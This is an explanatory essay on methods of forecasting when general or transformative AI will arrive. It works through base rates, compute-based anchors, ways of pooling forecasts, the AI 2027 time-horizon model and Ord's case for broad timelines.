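### A base rate for something nobody has built

Nobody has built general AI, so there are no past successes to count. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes. By the end of 2020, researchers had tried to build general AI for 64 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field. If each year counts as one failure, the rule gives a 1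 in 66 chance of success in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argues that this is far too optimistic. In 1956, the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaces the 50% with a first-year probability of 1/N, chosen by looking at comparable projects. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the chance of success within m years:

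P = m / (n + N + m − 1)

With his preferred first-year probability of 1/300, the chance of general AI by 2036 is 16 / (64 + 300 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. He defines general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

To choose N, Davidson listed 11 major goals that scientific and technical fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. The list favours fields that succeeded, so he assumed a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. Mathematicians have settled well-known conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Because technologies that transform work and society have been rare, he took 1/130 as an upper limit from that comparison. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

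| First-year probability | Yearly chance after 64 years of failure | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

A long record of failure is weak evidence against general AI if the goal looked hard from the start. If the yearly chance of success began at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. The failures alone therefore can't justify putting the chance of general AI by 2036 at 1%. Someone who gives that estimate must also have expected from the start that the project would take many centuries, or have other evidence.

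Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, because far more people and computers are used for AI research now than in 1956. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research to date as one attempt or, alternatively, each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system. Both quantities have grown quickly, so more attempts fit into a year, and the central estimates for 2036 rise to 8% and 15% respectively. He gave each of the three ways of counting a starting weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that general AI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made early success look likely. This gave general AI an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, with plausible values for 2036 from 1% to 18%.

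Oddly, this reweighting can make a more optimistic starting assumption produce a lower forecast, as Davidson describes in the online discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Someone might start with a 20% chance that general AI is impossible and otherwise trust Laplace's rule. Because the rule made early success almost certain, 64 years of failure raise the chance that general AI is impossible above 90%, and the forecast for 2036 falls below 2%. With a first-year probability of 1/100 instead of 1/2, the forecast would be 6.3%.

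*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* is a LessWrong post that explains the method. One commenter objects that AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial" and calls the approach useless. In his report, Davidson defends the trials as a convenient way to spread probability over time. He also modelled general AI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. In that version, the yearly chance of success started much lower than in his main model but came within a factor of two of it after a few decades.

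The method's more serious weakness is that it deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. In 2021, Davidson knew that general AI was unlikely within a few years, but his formula gave those years as much weight as later ones. He calculated that if general AI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. No system met his definition by then, so the lower figure now applies.

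The 4.6% chance of general AI by 2036 is only a starting point, and a forecaster can update it with evidence about AI itself. It is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 21. If the progress of recent years is ten times as likely if general AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, the odds become about 1 to 2, or 33%. The factor of ten is invented, and a forecaster has to justify any factor they use.

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence several times in this calculation. Benchmark scores, company revenue and the amount of code that AI writes might each seem to justify multiplying the odds by five. Applying all three factors raises the probability from 4.6% to 86%. But if all three measures reflect a single improvement in the underlying models, only one factor of five applies, and the probability rises to 19%.

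### Extending a trend to an assumed requirement

The best-known forecast based on compute is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which she wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much training compute transformative AI would need and when a developer could afford it. Epoch AI describes her method in a 2023 review of published forecasts.

Cotra based her estimates of the compute requirement on biology. One is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another is all the computation evolution performed to produce that brain. Others are the compute needed to train a neural network whose parameter count is comparable to the size of the brain or the human genome. For these, she also varied how long the network must work before its result can be judged, since longer tasks require more compute per training example.

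The estimates run from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. Cotra weighted each anchor and combined the resulting distribution with forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, hardware prices and spending. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

The table extends the earlier example of a thousandfold increase in effective compute to larger increases, still assuming that physical compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, reaching R times today's effective compute takes ln R / ln(5g) years. The values of g are published estimates, ranging from 1.7 for matching AlexNet to 10 in Ho's judgement for 2026.

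| Yearly efficiency gain | Needs 1,000× | Needs 1 million× | Needs 1 trillion× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 3.2 years | 6.5 years | 12.9 years |
| 3× | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| 6× | 2.0 years | 4.1 years | 8.1 years |
| 10× | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 7.1 years |

The unmeasured requirement again affects the wait more than the measured rate of efficiency gain does. Moving from the slowest gain to the fastest shortens the wait for a millionfold requirement by three years. At a threefold gain, raising the requirement from a thousandfold to a trillionfold lengthens the wait by more than seven years. The waits in the last column are probably too short, because ten years of fivefold growth would multiply physical compute almost ten million times, and money, chips or electricity would probably run short first.

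Cotra's anchors span a much wider range than the requirements in the table. Even if effective compute grew 15-fold every year, it would take 24 years to go from her lowest estimate to her highest.

A forecaster who doesn't know the requirement can spread probability over several values, as Cotra did. For example, someone might give a 25% chance to the thousandfold requirement, 45% to the millionfold one, 20% to the trillionfold one and 10% to the possibility that no amount of compute is enough with current methods. If efficiency triples every year, the chance of general AI is then 25% within three years, 70% within six and 90% within eleven. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the chance reaches those levels after about two, four and eight years. The weights are guesses, but writing them down lets readers see where they disagree.

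Forecasters can check some inputs within a few years. Davidson, relying on Cotra's tentative forecasts, assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, an improvement of about 33% a year. Epoch AI's later figure for AI chips is 49% a year since 2023. Forecasters cannot check the computation requirement in this way until someone builds the AI in question.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040 but kept the same model. According to Epoch AI, she did this partly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and partly because she had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough.

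### Two ways to average forecasts

If one forecast gives transformative AI a 10% chance by some date and another gives it 60%, the simplest way to pool them is to average them, which gives 35%. The other common rule is to take the geometric mean of their odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so the two forecasts have odds of 0.11 and 1.5. The square root of their product is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 29%.

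Averaging the probabilities and taking the geometric mean of the odds differ most when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, the average is about 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 3%. If one forecaster gives exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, whatever the others forecast.

Whether to use the average or the geometric mean of odds depends on why the forecasts differ. The average suits rival models when at most one of them has the right assumptions. The chance of transformative AI is then the sum, over all the models, of the chance that the model is right times the probability it gives. This formula has the same form as the model-error formula, with several models in place of one argument and a fallback. The geometric mean of odds suits forecasts from people who have each considered everything they know. If a well-informed person gives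 0.1%, this may reflect knowledge that the others lack, and a plain average would lose most of that information.

Epoch AI used both rules in its review. Eight staff members weighted five forecasts from explicit models by how likely they thought it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially right. The table shows the average weights.

| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
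|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Past shifts to new kinds of economy | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Rate of major AI insights | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Simulating a scanned human brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Weighted average | | 8% | 27% | 54% |

Averaging the columns directly gives 6%, 29% and 51%. Epoch AI's figures differ slightly because its researchers fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and then averaged the curves. The geometric mean of odds would give about 24% for 2050.

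The choice of weights makes a bigger difference. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. The five models combined give about a 41% chance by 2050 with the first person's weights and 16% with the second's. Pooling therefore still requires judgement, though it limits what people have to judge.

Epoch AI also weighted five forecasts based on judgement, from Cotra, Karnofsky, a survey of AI researchers, Metaculus users, and a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety. The geometric mean of their odds gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 57% by 2050. The median was 2045, compared with 2089 for the pooled models. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters were using information that no model included, probably about recent progress in machine learning.

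Epoch AI kept the two groups of forecasts apart. Averaging them would count some evidence twice, because Cotra's personal forecast uses her own model and Karnofsky drew on both Cotra's and Davidson's work. The forecasts also concern slightly different events. Samotsvety's, for instance, was about an AI system that could pass a very demanding version of the Turing test.

Davidson's base rate is low partly because he left out all evidence about current AI systems. Averaging it with the forecast from Cotra's model, which uses this evidence, can therefore lower the result for no good reason. But forecasters still need a fallback in case Cotra's model is wrong, and a base rate can serve as one if they first update it with whatever evidence doesn't depend on that model.

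### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Pooling limits how far one unusual argument can move a forecast. Karnofsky defended a similar limit for decisions in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the question from several perspectives and gives more weight to robust conclusions, which would probably stay the same if the person learned more.

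Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people to colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and discounts the estimates for uncertainty. In Karnofsky's example, the discounts divide the vaccine estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and it is easy to get an estimate that large by imagining enough future people. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of the space charity but gives it little weight because it is so speculative. The vaccine charity's better track record and support from experts can then outweigh it.

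Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another has no more influence than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising. Karnofsky thinks this leads to better decisions, because a long chain of reasoning can go badly wrong if one step is missing or misjudged. He also points out that successful prediction systems usually combine several models and don't let an outlier dominate.

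The weighted average has a similar limit. A model with a weight of 10% can move the pooled probability by at most ten percentage points. If every other model gives 50% and this one gives one in a billion, the average is 45%. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds has no such limit and would give 11%. But cluster thinking is also meant to prevent Pascal's mugging, and limiting a model's effect on the probability doesn't do that when the possible loss is enormous.

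Karnofsky acknowledges that cluster thinking has drawbacks. People find it hard to explain how they weigh their perspectives, so others can't easily correct them. Cluster thinking also favours conventional views, which a forecast of unprecedented change will contradict even if it is right. Karnofsky says he was slow to accept several ideas he now considers very important, including some views about global catastrophic risks. They had looked to him like naive chains of logic, and he had underestimated how much research supported them.

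He therefore uses sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. AI forecasters can do much the same. An explicit calculation like the one for effective compute shows which assumption matters most, which is useful even to someone who puts little trust in the resulting date.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The timelines model for *AI 2027* shows how much depends on the assumptions a forecaster adds to a trend. The trend is in METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks involve software.

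METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Going from 320 minutes to a month of human work, or about 167 hours, takes five more doublings. This would take about 15 months at the recent rate and about 32 at the long-run rate. To turn such a trend into a date for AI that can take over coding, a forecaster must also decide how long a horizon is enough, which is another requirement that hasn't been measured.

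*AI 2027* adds two assumptions that bring the date forward. One is that AI will speed up AI research before it can do all of that research. The other is that growth in the horizon may be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. There is some reason to expect this, because the skills needed for a one-year project may be nearly enough for a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might require new abilities.

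The table shows how shrinking doubling times affect a forecast by comparing a constant doubling time with one that falls by 10% with each doubling. In both cases, the next doubling is assumed to take four months.

| Doublings still needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
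| 40 | 160 months | 39 months |

If the doubling time stays constant, each extra doubling adds four months, but if doubling times shrink, the total can never exceed 40 months, however many doublings are needed. An AI system that needs 40 doublings instead of 20 has a horizon about a million times shorter, but with shrinking doubling times it would reach the goal only four months later. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the next doubling and on how quickly later ones shrink, and hardly at all on how capable AI is now. There is little evidence about how quickly doubling times will shrink. If faster AI research also made all progress 1.5 times as fast, the 35 months for 20 doublings would become 23.

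The most detailed criticism comes from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, much of the criticism concerns the superexponential curve and its lack of justification. The response's author shared this doubt and had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the model's code.

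Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, released a new version in June 2025. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) says that the new version addresses some of the objections but that most still apply. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to a disagreement about how closely a model has to match past data, and considers titotal's standard too strict in several places.

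A constant doubling time and a slowly shrinking one look almost the same over a few doublings, so past data isn't enough to choose between them. METR's figures show a faster trend since 2024, which fits both a superexponential curve and a single change from one steady rate to a faster one. The single change would lead to much later forecast dates than the superexponential curve.

The *AI 2027* forecasters accept that their model is imperfect but consider it the least bad one. They say publishing it shows where their dates come from and gives others something to improve. This is a good defence of publishing the model, but it doesn't show how much weight the model deserves. A formal model can be worse than none if its precision makes people trust it too much. The economist Paul Samuelson, for example, repeatedly forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. A forecaster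 who gives the *AI 2027* model some weight should therefore also give weight to a version with constant doubling times.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, revises their estimates again. It puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, now gives 2030 as his median year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

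### Planning for a broad range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) that the median leaves out most of the information in Kokotajlo's forecast. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five and completely misunderstand the forecast.

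Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He argues that most people should have a similarly broad forecast, because well-informed experts disagree by decades and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the experts outside it are wrong. Many of those experts also have broad forecasts, which overlap a great deal. He suggests that simply averaging the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil would be reasonable.

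Some experts may have much better evidence than others, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that a forecast should be this broad. But forecasters' short-range accuracy correlates only weakly with their long-range views, which makes it hard to tell which experts have the better evidence. The experts could also share a mistake, in which case even the average of their forecasts would be too narrow.

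A forecast spread over many years should change only a little when an early date passes without the predicted event. Kokotajlo gives about a 10% chance that AI will reach his threshold by 2027. If it doesn't, and nothing else changes, his 50% chance by 2030 should fall to about 44%. Ord expects many people to consider *AI 2027* refuted when 2027 ends, because the media often presented the scenario as a precise prediction.

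He also warns governments against misusing the uncertainty in two ways. One is to pick whichever plausible date suits them, which he compares to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, by which time it may be too late for anything but crude emergency measures.

Ord recommends that governments and researchers prepare more for early transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may focus too much on early arrival. Many of them neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to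 have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

The same calculation works for people who expect transformative AI sooner. If a five-year project would do three times as much good as a one-year project, and the one-year project is sure to finish before transformative AI arrives, the longer one is still better unless the chance of transformative AI within five years is above two thirds. Ord adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now, while few people are doing it, which favours short projects. After allowing for these factors, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

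Plans for later dates also have to work under different conditions. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, today's leading companies may have failed, China may have built its own advanced chip industry, and public opinion about AI may have changed completely. Ord therefore advises people making such plans to rely less on the companies and politicians who are powerful now, and to avoid statements that would damage their own credibility if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.
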